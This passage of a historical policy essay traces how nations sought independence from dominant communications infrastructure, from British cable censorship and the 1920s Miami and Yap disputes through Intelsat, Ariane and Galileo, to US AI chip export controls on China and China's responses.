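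That makes deliberate delay of those eleven telegrams unlikely, but military messages were a poor test of whether officials had leaked business secrets. The American evidence was weak too. Fifty-two of the complaints were about two years old, and the State Department wanted the complainants' names kept confidential, so Britain could not answer each complaint.

A Senate subcommittee began hearings on cables on 15 December 1920. Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, testified on the first day that nobody needed to fear censorship in peacetime. According to the Morning Oregonian's *Cable War Kept Up* (1920), he said that censorship required a very large organization and that European countries had generally broken theirs up. But cable executives later told the senators that since censorship ended, Britain had required their companies to hand over copies of telegrams passing through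 London. The Official Secrets Act of 1920 explicitly empowered British ministers to demand such copies.

Geddes denied that messages were delayed or leaked to British firms, but he did not say in his reply whether the government collected copies for itself. Americans therefore had good reason to fear interception, although the charge of commercial spying remained unproven.

### The plan for a single communications union

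The American government first sought shared rules, and in October 1920 it hosted a conference in Washington with Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Censorship on Cables* (1920) reported that the American delegates wanted peacetime messages to be free from control and censorship. By December, the Morning Oregonian reported, the conference had tentatively agreed that governments should not censor messages that were only passing through a relay point. Such a rule would have protected the kind of transit messages that Britain had censored during the Boer War.

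John's *When Techno-Diplomacy Failed* describes a larger plan at the same conference for a Universal Electrical Communications Union. It would have replaced the International Telegraph Union and regulated telegraphs, telephones, cables and radio together. Its main American supporter was Walter Rogers, a journalist who had run a government news service during the war. Rogers wanted cheap international news. He thought governments should run radio stations and cable companies should operate as public utilities, with low prices and heavy traffic.

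American customers liked much of this. The US Chamber of Commerce and several other business groups endorsed a new union, and newspaper publishers asked for low, uniform rates. Communications companies opposed the plan. Western Union and Commercial Cable feared strict regulation by an organization whose other members mostly owned their own telegraphs. AT&T, the telephone company, objected that the conference had excluded corporate experts. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a new company with close ties to the Navy, published a pamphlet in May 1921 that called the plan a British attempt to bring radio under the same control as cables.

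RCA had some reason to be suspicious, because John thinks a British Post Office official probably wrote the first draft. But Rogers also distrusted British power over cables and hoped the union would limit it. The plan failed after Wilson, its most important supporter, left office in March 1921. The United States never joined the old telegraph union, although it became a founding member of its successor in 1932.

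### Warships at Miami

The State Department also used landing rights to pressure a British monopoly in South America. The Western Telegraph Company had the exclusive right to connect Brazil's coastal cities by cable until 1933. The American company All America Cables was strong on the continent's west coast. Its position dated from the 1880s and 1890s, when its founder, James Scrymser, outmanoeuvred John Pender's British companies in Chile, as Britton and Ahvenainen (2004) recount in *Showdown in South America*.

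In 1920 Western Union planned a cable from Miami to Barbados, where it would meet a new line from Brazil run by Western Telegraph, a British company. Messages between the United States and Brazil could then avoid a detour through Europe. The State Department objected that the cable would strengthen the British monopoly. Elihu Root Jr., representing All America Cables, told the Senate hearing that Western Union had agreed to give Western Telegraph all its American business for the region. Carlton replied for Western Union that the government was protecting All America, which had monopolies of its own in Colombia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

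The British cable ship *Colonia*, chartered by Western Union, left London on 15 July with more than 7,000 tons of cable. On 3 August, while the ship was heading for Miami, the British embassy ordered it by radio not to start work. Wilson had sent destroyers to stop the cable landing. PK Porthcurno names four destroyers, while *Blocking a Cable* (1920), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*, gives five. American officers told the *Colonia*'s captain that they could use force if necessary.

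The Navy accepted that it could not stop work outside American territorial waters. The *Colonia* therefore attached the end of the cable to a buoy beyond the three-mile limit and laid the rest to Barbados. This left Western Union with a cable that stopped just short of Florida. Carlton later mocked the operation as the "bloodless and historic battle of Miami".

On 5 March 1921, the day after Warren Harding became president, Western Union's ship, the *Robert C. Clowry*, picked up the loose end of the cable. *U. S. Sub Chaser Fires Shot at Cable Ship*, an American newspaper report, describes how a small naval vessel fired across the ship's bow about four miles from the coast. The Navy arrested the crew and released them that night. Carlton said the *Clowry* was only testing the cable. Some later versions of the story seem to confuse this incident with the *Colonia*'s visit, when nobody fired.

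Western Union's legal challenge to the Navy had reached the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law. An act of 27 May 1921 required a license from the president to land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country. The president could withhold or revoke a license for several reasons, including to help American companies obtain landing rights abroad. The law journal article *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States* (Wilson, 1922) argued that the act confirmed a policy dating from at least 1869. The act also removed the uncertainty about whether a president could control cable landings without a statute.

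The new Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, used this power to bargain. In a July 1922 telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, he wrote that the United States refused cables from any country that denied similar privileges to American companies. Western Telegraph had offered to give up its exclusive rights, but only once the South American governments had accepted waivers from both it and All America. Hughes was still waiting for Argentina. The museum's account attributes the end of the dispute to a court victory for Western Union by late June 1922, but the telegram shows that the company still had no license in July.

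Britain could also put pressure on American companies, and was opposing their applications for cable facilities in the Portuguese Azores. Harvey reported in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State* that the refusal at Miami had made the British government pay special attention to its own company's objections in the Azores. A Foreign Office official said Britain might keep opposing the Americans even if Western Union got its license.

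The United States was now using the same kind of control over cable landing sites that had helped make Britain powerful. This could open markets to American companies, but American customers had to wait for a direct cable to Brazil.

### Yap and Germany's former cables

Germany gave up its ocean cables to the main Allied powers in the peace treaty, but the Allies disagreed about how to divide them. The Spectator reported in December 1920 that at the Washington conference Britain and Italy had accepted an American proposal for joint ownership. France and Japan wanted to keep the cables they had captured.

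The most difficult case was Yap, the relay island for Germany's Pacific cables. Before the war, it had given the United States a second route to China. Japan occupied the island during the war and moved the end of the Shanghai cable to the Loochoo Islands, south of Japan. *Island of Yap*, a New Zealand newspaper report, noted that this cut the American route to Shanghai through Guam and Yap.

*The Yap Controversy and its Significance* (Rattan, 1972) traces the dispute to the Paris peace talks of 1919. Wilson had asked for Yap to come under international control. But the minutes of 7 May recorded only that Japan would have a mandate, a right to govern on behalf of the League of Nations, over the German islands north of the equator. Japan and Britain argued that this included Yap.

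Hughes avoided the argument about what Wilson had accepted. In April 1921 he wrote that the United States shared the right to dispose of Germany's possessions, could give up its share only by treaty, and had given up nothing because it had not ratified the Treaty of Versailles. Britain was in an awkward position because it had promised during the war to support Japan's claim. Geddes told Hughes that Britain would have to recognize that claim unless Japan changed its mind.

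In June 1921 Japan offered the Americans equal cable rights on Yap but did not mention radio. The US Navy thought its radio station on Guam was sufficient, but Hughes still wanted the right to build a station on Yap. An American official, John MacMurray, suggested a compromise in which the Americans would have this right but not use it while Japan maintained an adequate station.

The *Treaty Between the United States and Japan* (1922), signed on 11 February, let Americans land and operate cables on Yap without a license, taxes or landing charges, and barred Japan from censoring or supervising any messages there. In return, the United States accepted Japan's administration of all the islands in the mandate.

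The ban on censorship had no exception for war or public security, so it went much further than the St Petersburg convention of 1875. It required little of Japan, since Yap was a small relay station with little traffic of its own. Messages to Shanghai still had to pass through the Loochoo Islands, where the ban did not apply. That connection was also insecure. The U.S. State Department's *Executive Order No. 3600* (1921) set out a provisional arrangement for using the cables from Guam through Yap to the Loochoo Islands, and either government could end the arrangement with 30 days' notice.

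American concerns included naval strategy as well as cables. Rattan finds that by January 1918 naval planners wanted some of the islands for bases and feared that Japan could use others to threaten Guam and the Philippines. The Yap dispute is therefore weaker evidence than the Miami dispute of resentment over telegraph dependence.

### The founding of RCA

Radio could connect two stations without a landing place in between. Before the war, the leading American commercial radio company was a subsidiary of Marconi's British firm. Governments remembered that the British firm had refused to exchange messages with rival equipment. The US Navy had run the subsidiary's high-power stations during the war and did not want them to return to British control.

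The dispute centred on the Alexanderson alternator, a large spinning machine made by the American company General Electric. Older spark transmitters sent out bursts of radio waves that quickly died away and spread their energy over many frequencies. The alternator produced a steady wave at a single frequency, so more of its power reached a distant receiver tuned to that frequency. In early 1919 the Marconi company was negotiating to buy many alternators and wanted exclusive use of them.

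In April 1919 two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, urged General Electric not to make the deal, arguing that it would give Britain the same hold over radio that it had over cables. General Electric agreed, but lost its most important customer for the machines. It therefore created RCA, an American company that could use them. RCA began in October 1919 and took over American Marconi's stations and business, while General Electric bought out the British parent's shares. RCA's rules required American directors and limited foreigners to a fifth of the stock.

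Headrick describes General Electric and the Navy as the founders of RCA. The Navy owned no part of the company, but its officers had started the effort to create it, and its wartime control of the stations left American Marconi in a weak bargaining position. General Electric also had a business motive, because it wanted to sell transmitters.

RCA did not make the United States fully independent. A radio link needed a station at each end, so RCA had to work with Marconi to send messages to Britain. But it could exchange messages directly with France and Germany, whereas cable messages to those countries would usually have crossed British territory.

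### Long-wave radio and cables

The first transatlantic radio stations used waves at least three kilometres long. An antenna works poorly if it is much shorter than the wavelength, so these stations had to be enormous. The French station at Sainte-Assise had 16 towers, each almost as high as the Eiffel Tower, according to Headrick, and used 1,000 kilowatts of electricity.

| | Submarine cable | Long-wave radio | Shortwave radio |
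|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7 million across the Atlantic | Up to $4 million for a pair of transatlantic stations | One-twentieth of a long-wave station with the same reach |
| Electricity | No comparable figure | 1,000 kilowatts at Sainte-Assise | One-fiftieth of a long-wave station |
| Speed | Up to about 200 words a minute on the newest lines | Much slower | Up to 200 words a minute |
| Interception | Needed access to the cable or a station | Possible with a suitable receiver | Possible with a suitable receiver |

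Long-wave radio was cheaper to build than a cable but less reliable. Storms and equipment failures could interrupt it, while cables worked day and night. Cable costs varied. Time's *Science Cable* reported that a new line between New York and London would cost only about $4 million and be eight times as fast as any existing one. Engineers had wrapped its copper core in a magnetic alloy, which reduced the smearing of signals that had slowed earlier cables.

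By 1923 RCA had 30 percent of North Atlantic traffic and 50 percent of Pacific traffic. Headrick attributes this to a shortage of cable capacity rather than to better technology. The cables were full after the war, and a company could build a radio station much faster than it could lay another cable.

The United States had 3,400 kilowatts of high-power radio capacity that year, France 3,150, the British Empire 700 and Germany 600. The British government was short of money and already had cables to its empire, so it hesitated to pay for radio. Marconi had proposed an imperial radio network in 1910, but its first link, from England to Egypt, opened only in April 1922. France had few cables and invested heavily in radio to avoid using British ones.

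These figures are too narrow to prove Headrick's conclusion that Britain's dominance of world communications had vanished. They measure the power of radio transmitters, not the number of messages, and leave out cables. Britain had lost its lead in radio, the newest technology, but its cables still carried a large share of the world's telegrams.

### Shortwave and the British merger

Marconi brought about the change that ruined the cable companies. In 1924 he tested radio waves only tens of metres long, which can travel great distances by bouncing between the ground and the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. Because the waves are short, an antenna of manageable size can also focus them into a beam aimed at one distant receiver, which wastes less power.

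Marconi's shortwave signals from England reached Montreal, Buenos Aires and Sydney for 23 and a half hours a day. By Headrick's figures, shortwave equipment to replace a $4 million pair of long-wave stations would have cost about $200,000. A shortwave station could have matched Sainte-Assise with 20 kilowatts instead of 1,000. Marconi admitted in 1926 that his earlier choice of long waves, which other companies had copied, had been a mistake.

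In August 1924 Parliament approved an agreement for Marconi to build shortwave stations that would connect Britain with Canada, South Africa, India and Australia. The British Post Office operated the British end and charged fourpence a word to Australia, one-twelfth of the cable price. Within six months of opening, its service had taken 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia and half of the transpacific traffic. French shortwave took 70 percent of the traffic between France and Indochina within a year.

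The Eastern group could not survive at those prices. It announced that it would close, sell its cables and distribute its reserves to shareholders. In January 1928, Britain and the other governments of the empire held a conference in London. The conference concluded that the cables could not compete in an open market but still had strategic value, and recommended merging them with radio.

The merger took effect in April 1929, combining the Eastern group's cables with Marconi's overseas radio business in a new company, Imperial and International Communications (renamed Cable and Wireless in 1934). The company also bought government cables, including the one across the Pacific, and leased the Post Office's shortwave stations for £250,000 a year. The shortwave service had earned the Post Office a surplus of about £274,000 by March 1929, and the government expected radio profits to pay for keeping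 the cables.

This was a heavy burden on the company, especially once the Depression reduced its business. Other countries were less willing to bear such costs. Western Union kept only its most profitable cables, and France abandoned its own.

### Why Britain kept unprofitable cables

Britain kept even barely used cables, such as the one between Sierra Leone and Ascension Island, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million a year. It kept them for secrecy, because a foreign government could pick up radio messages with a receiver on its own territory. Ferris notes that radio also encouraged governments to send more messages, which gave eavesdroppers more material.

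With radio, Britain could therefore no longer cut off a dependent state simply by closing a relay station or lifting a cable. However, radio messages were easier to intercept, because any country with good receivers, including Britain, could listen to them. Codes gave some protection, but Germany's experience during the war had shown how unreliable they could be.

The Second World War supported Britain's decision to keep its cable network, which had looked obsolete in 1929 but turned out to be fairly cheap insurance. Headrick writes that Britain's cable messages to the United States and the empire remained secret, while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio messages. The cables also provided extra capacity when every means of communication was full, during the war and for several years afterwards.

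### Political resentment and commercial demand

Political distrust most affected who owned the new radio stations. Without the Navy's intervention, the Marconi company might have obtained exclusive use of the best American transmitter and kept its American subsidiary. France also had a clear political motive for investing in radio. In both countries, memories of British censorship made it easier to argue for a national system.

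Demand and price explain why customers changed from cable to radio better than resentment of Britain does. RCA grew when the cables were too full to take more business. Shortwave provides stronger evidence, because many of the customers who left the cables for it were sending telegrams within the British Empire. They moved from one British service to another because it was much cheaper, so resentment of Britain cannot explain their choice.

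In 1923 about 70 percent of North Atlantic traffic still went by cable, and the busiest of those cables touched British or Canadian soil. Schwoch writes in *The American Radio Industry and Its Latin American Activities, 1900-1939* that radio had circumvented the world's dependence on European cables by the 1920s, but for the United States this was true only in the later 1920s, if then.

American and French investment in radio did not clearly overtake Britain's until 1923, 24 years after Britain first censored cables worldwide. The American campaign over Miami, Yap and RCA weakened some British advantages within about three years, but most Atlantic messages still went by cable. When a much cheaper service became available, most telegrams to India and Australia moved to it within six months.

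## Satellites: a shared system under American leadership, 1964–1979

A communications satellite picked up a signal from one ground station, strengthened it and sent it down to another, so two countries could exchange calls without a chain of relay islands or landing rights from a third country. But in 1964 only the United States had built and launched one. That year it offered other countries shares in a single worldwide system, Intelsat, which some writers now propose as a model for AI.

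### Why the United States offered shares

American officials knew that their advantage was temporary. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, prepared for talks in Rome in February 1964, estimated that Europe would need at least several years to launch communications satellites on its own rockets, and said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" until then. The United States wanted one global system that reflected American leadership, rather than several competing ones. It also thought that some European participation would make the system more commercially viable.

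The United States could not run an international satellite telephone service alone, since every call needed a ground station and a telephone network at each end. Whalen notes in *Communications Satellites*, a short history for NASA, that Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan already had ground stations when the first commercial satellite went up in 1965. The second transatlantic telephone cable had already set a precedent for joint ownership. Ashley explains in *International Communications* that the American company AT&T and the French and German postal administrations had paid for the cable together and owned it in proportion to their use.

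The American member was the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that Congress created in 1962. Comsat wanted to negotiate with each country separately, but the European governments insisted on negotiating together, and the Americans gave way. Europeans also disliked an American plan to reserve half the capacity for military use. According to the State Department papers, Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system. The Defense Department eventually built its own satellites.

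The United States was less eager for the Soviet Union to join. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended delaying talks with Soviet officials until June 1964, when agreement with Europe would be close enough to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". At those talks the Soviet delegation objected to American majority control based on telephone traffic, and the Soviet Union stayed out.

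### How the votes worked

The *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) gave each member a percentage of the whole system rather than a particular satellite. Each member's votes equalled its share of the costs. A legal note, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), lists the starting shares of the 19 original members. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

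Comsat held 61 of the 100 votes at the start, so it could win an ordinary vote by itself. Important decisions, such as the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 at the start. The other members together had only 39, so nothing could pass without Comsat. The European members had 30.5 between them, enough to block Comsat on important decisions if they stayed united.

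This protection was weaker for the first global system. If the committee had not chosen a type of satellite within 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The same rule applied to that system's budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 votes, so Comsat could then outvote a united Europe with their support.

New members reduced existing members' shares, but the agreement limited the newcomers' combined share to 17 percent, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.6 percent. Comsat also managed the system. It prepared the budgets, recommended the satellites and chose the contractors, though the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000.

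The 1964 agreement was temporary, and members began negotiating a permanent one in 1969. They completed the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) two years later, and it came into force in February 1973.

| | 1964 agreement | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the satellites | The members, in undivided shares | Intelsat itself |
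| Basis of each member's share | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use |
| General policy | Committee voting by share | Assembly with one vote per country |
| Operations | Same committee | Board of about 20 governors, voting by share |
| Largest possible American vote | 61 percent | 40 percent of the board |
| Manager | Comsat | Staff responsible to the board, after a transition |

The board could make an important decision with the approval of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. Comsat had lost its veto because the United States, with 40 percent of the votes, could still block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second.

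### What members gained and what they resented

Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, went into orbit over the Atlantic in April 1965. According to Whalen, it had almost ten times the capacity of the submarine telephone cables at about a tenth of the price. Intelsat reached global coverage in July 1969, days before half a billion people watched the first Moon landing. Over the following decades, the price telephone companies paid for a circuit fell from almost $100,000 to a few thousand dollars. The 1971 agreement required Intelsat to serve all areas of the world without discrimination and to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. Unlike the telegraph treaties, which had set rules for networks that others owned, Intelsat gave small member countries part ownership of the network and a vote in the assembly.

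Manufacturing caused more resentment than service did. The 1964 agreement required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among member countries only when bids were comparable. American firms usually had the advantage because they had started earlier and could draw on NASA's research. Two of them, Hughes and TRW, built the first three generations of satellites. By the early 1970s the United States had supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital, but American suppliers had received 92 percent of its spending. Comsat also kept much of the research for its own laboratories. After other members complained, it raised the share given to outside contractors from 13 percent in 1968 to 50 percent in 1972.

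Members could use inventions from jointly funded contracts royalty-free in the shared system, but the agreement excluded anything to do with rockets. Members owned the satellites jointly but still depended on the United States to launch them.

### The request to launch Symphonie

France and West Germany began the Symphonie project in 1967 to build two experimental communications satellites. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the project as originally a competitor to Intelsat. France also had several other uses in mind, including television for French-speaking countries and educational programmes for Quebec. The satellites were supposed to launch on Europa II, a European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO) rocket whose success was uncertain.

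The American government already had a policy for such requests. In September 1965, President Johnson had approved a directive that ruled out significant help to foreign communications satellites outside Intelsat. He softened it in 1967, but the revised text still committed the United States to a single global system and allowed the government to refuse to supply space technology, according to the excerpt in CSIS's *NSAM 338* (1965). *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)* reproduces a clause that applied the policy through export licenses.

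In 1968 the directors of Symphonie asked NASA to launch both satellites. NASA replied in October that it would launch them for a fee if the two sides could agree that the project was experimental. A few days later James O'Connell, Johnson's telecommunications adviser, explained the policy's purpose in a memorandum, which is in the same file as O'Malley's *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968). No country could set up a regional system without a launch, O'Connell wrote, and this was "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments to INTELSAT". He advised against promising a launch even to Canada before the coming Intelsat conference, because France would ask for the same treatment. He also feared that regional systems would help the Soviet Union start a rival network in Asia.

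The French reaction was milder at first than later accounts suggest. According to a telegram from the American embassy in Paris, in the same White House file, Robert Aubinière, the head of the French space agency, personally thought the reply was good. A foreign ministry official was pleased that it was favourable, but regretted that the American definition of "experimental" was so narrow and seemed to exclude regular government messages. In a 1991 interview, Aubinière gave a harsher interpretation, saying that Symphonie's directors had understood that the United States would refuse to launch European communications satellites once they went into regular service. Both accounts may be accurate, since a launch for two experimental satellites was useful but gave no assurance about later ones.

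### A launch promise that changed in four months

Europe soon asked for that assurance. NASA had invited it to help develop the Space Shuttle and other new spacecraft, but Europe could not afford both this and its own rocket. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* called Europe's demand for guaranteed launches the most difficult political issue in the talks.

The dispute was about Article XIV of the new Intelsat agreement. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the assembly, which would judge whether the system would do Intelsat significant economic harm. The assembly's findings were only recommendations, but a country without its own rocket relied on the United States for launches and therefore on how it responded to the findings.

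In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told the Europeans that the United States would launch a satellite unless Intelsat made a negative finding, regardless of how the United States had voted. The offer depended on a substantial European contribution to the new spacecraft. Europeans understood it to mean that opponents would need a two-thirds vote to stop a satellite. With 77 members voting, 26 supporters would have been enough to prevent that.

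Comsat objected in December. Johnson replied in January 1971, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that supporters would have to win a two-thirds vote themselves and that failure would count as a negative finding. Supporters now needed 52 votes, and 26 opponents could stop them. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of winning such a vote against American opposition. He told Comsat's president in a covering note that he had used the language Comsat supplied, with slight revisions. He told the Europeans about the change on 5 February, four months after the original offer.

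Later that year the United States stopped tying launches to European help with the Shuttle, but it kept the two-thirds rule. It also opposed a European plan to offer telephone and data services as far as North Africa and the Middle East. In October 1972 President Nixon promised launches for peaceful projects that were consistent with international agreements, but his promise did not settle the argument over Article XIV.

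### Why Europe built Ariane

A Europa II rocket failed in November 1971, and Europe cancelled the programme in April 1973. That July, European governments agreed to build Ariane, a new rocket based on a French design. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later wrote that France could never have secured this agreement if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions.

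Lebeau's claim fits the dispute that began in 1968, but the final contract for Symphonie came too late to have caused Europe's decision to build Ariane. France and West Germany signed the contract in June 1974, eleven months after that decision. They had also asked the Soviet Union to launch the satellites, but it could not do so before 1976. According to Inventing Europe, the American contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. *The utilization programme for the Symphonie satellite* explains that engineers then had to adapt the satellites to an American Thor Delta rocket. NASA launched them in December 1974 and August 1975.

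Europe also had reasons unrelated to Symphonie for building a rocket. ELDO dated from 1964, before the first American directive, and began because Britain wanted a civilian use for a missile it had already developed. Under Charles de Gaulle, France wanted independence from the United States in defence and technology, and it was developing nuclear missiles. European governments also feared that American firms would dominate electronics, computers and space.

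These motives did not persuade every government. Britain argued from 1966 that American rockets would be cheaper and better. West Germany withdrew its support for an independent launcher after the 1971 failure, and only France and Belgium supported one throughout. France won over the others with a bargain in which West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the Shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. Ariane's designers also kept its technology simple, which reduced the risk of repeating ELDO's cost overruns.

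American policy therefore gave French supporters of a European rocket a strong argument, but it did not create the project and was not enough to get it approved. Ariane first flew in December 1979, eleven years after NASA's reply about Symphonie. Intelsat soon became a customer, and Whalen notes that Ariane launched some of the organization's fifth-generation satellites.

### GPS and Galileo

Europe later duplicated an American system even though the United States had never cut off European access to it. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast timing signals, from which a receiver calculates its position. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region. The European Union approved the development of its own system, Galileo, in 2002 and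 began offering the first services in 2016.

Galileo's supporters also wanted contracts and a share of the market for receivers, so fear of denial was only one motive. But GPS was free and worked well, so Galileo's expense is hard to explain without that fear. The United States had less reason to share control of GPS than of Intelsat, because GPS, unlike an international call, needs no foreign partner. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their signals compatible, so one receiver could use both.

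### Why satellites produced both an institution and a workaround

Intelsat's members needed one another. A telephone company gained from every country that joined, and sharing satellites cost each member less than building its own. The United States needed foreign traffic and ground stations, so it had a reason to give up votes in 1971 to keep its partners. But it could launch satellites alone and had no need to share control of launches. Europe could use its own rocket for weather, scientific and military satellites even if it never competed with Intelsat.

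The United States could also change its promise of October 1970 more easily than its commitments to Intelsat members, who had shares and votes under a treaty. The 1970 promise was made in a letter, and within four months one American company had persuaded the government to reinterpret it.

The American monopoly on launches helped keep competitors away from Intelsat, so its early success is not a pure example of voluntary cooperation. But Intelsat outlasted that monopoly. In 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international satellite systems were in the American national interest, and an American company began to compete with Intelsat soon afterwards. Intelsat had 144 members in November 2000, according to the State Department, when they were preparing to privatize it.

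## American controls on chips for China, and China's response

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Like the American policy on satellite launches, the controls work by denying access, but their target is a rival with a large electronics industry. China has stockpiled chips, obtained others illegally, rented computing abroad and built its own. It has also restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need.

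### How the controls work

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule set a threshold of 4,800.

Because the rule used fixed thresholds, Nvidia could design chips to fall below them. At first the rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips at high speed, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. BIS removed that condition in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, whose rating of 2,368 was just below another threshold of 2,400. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed but faster memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters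 from memory again for each word or part of a word, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them.

The October 2022 rule also controlled certain chipmaking equipment, according to its official summary in the Federal Register. Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints a single layer in several exposures. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that SMIC made 7-nanometre-class chips this way in 2022, which experts had thought it could not do. The method is slow, and each extra exposure is another chance for a defect. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* tightened the equipment controls and added controls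 on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

The foreign direct product rule extends these limits to goods made in other countries. If a factory in Taiwan uses certain American technology or equipment to make a chip above the threshold, the chip can need an American license even if it never enters the United States. All advanced chip factories use some American equipment, and a factory that broke the rule could lose its supply of machines and spare parts. Britain's legal power over cables depended mainly on where they landed, but this rule gives the United States power over factories in other countries.

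### The reversals over the H20 and H200

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | End of A800 and H800 sales |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| April 2025 | License requirement stops H20 sales |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15 percent of the revenue going to the government |
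| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider H200 licenses case by case |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access |

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. That includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer B200. A seller has to show that exports to China will not delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

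An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to go to the United States before they can go to China. The American government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States.

Washington approved far more chips than China received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved the Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July.

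The Chinese government was the main obstacle. It restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, while several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

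These figures are hard to reconcile. Even if the whole $2.4 billion had been for the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000, far below the usual price of such a chip. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate is too high.

### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and the company received only the results. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to a law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

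In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the new rule would stop customers from using datacenters in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

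"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s, far fewer than the 100,000 or more chips in a leading training cluster. The limit also applies to the total across several datacenters if they share work as one system. A company might therefore still rent several small, unconnected groups of chips. It could use them to run finished models, since each request can go to a different site. It could not easily train a large model on them, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly.

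The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a datacenter owner buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a large Chinese customer, the change can require a license. Datacenters that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster expects disputes about earlier rentals, because BIS's statements about whether some of them were legal are contestable. The rule also tightened controls on chip exports to Brazil and several Southeast Asian countries.

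### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies stockpiled chips each time the United States left a model on sale. CSIS counted 790,000 A800s and H800s sold before the ban of October 2023, and projected that China would receive another 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in 2024 and 2025. China probably received fewer, because both governments interrupted H20 sales in 2025. Stockpiles only postpone a shortage, since newer chips soon outperform them.

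Smuggling is much harder to measure. CSIS left illegally imported chips out of its totals because it had no reliable way to count them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses and abuses compute unless sellers and cloud companies are required to identify their customers.

The best-documented case involved parts for Huawei's Ascend, the most important Chinese AI chip, which American rules barred TSMC from making. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei got around this by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Investigators who opened Ascend 910B and 910C chips found TSMC processors in every one. The foreign direct product rule clearly covered these wafers, but TSMC could obey it only if it knew who the real customer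 was.

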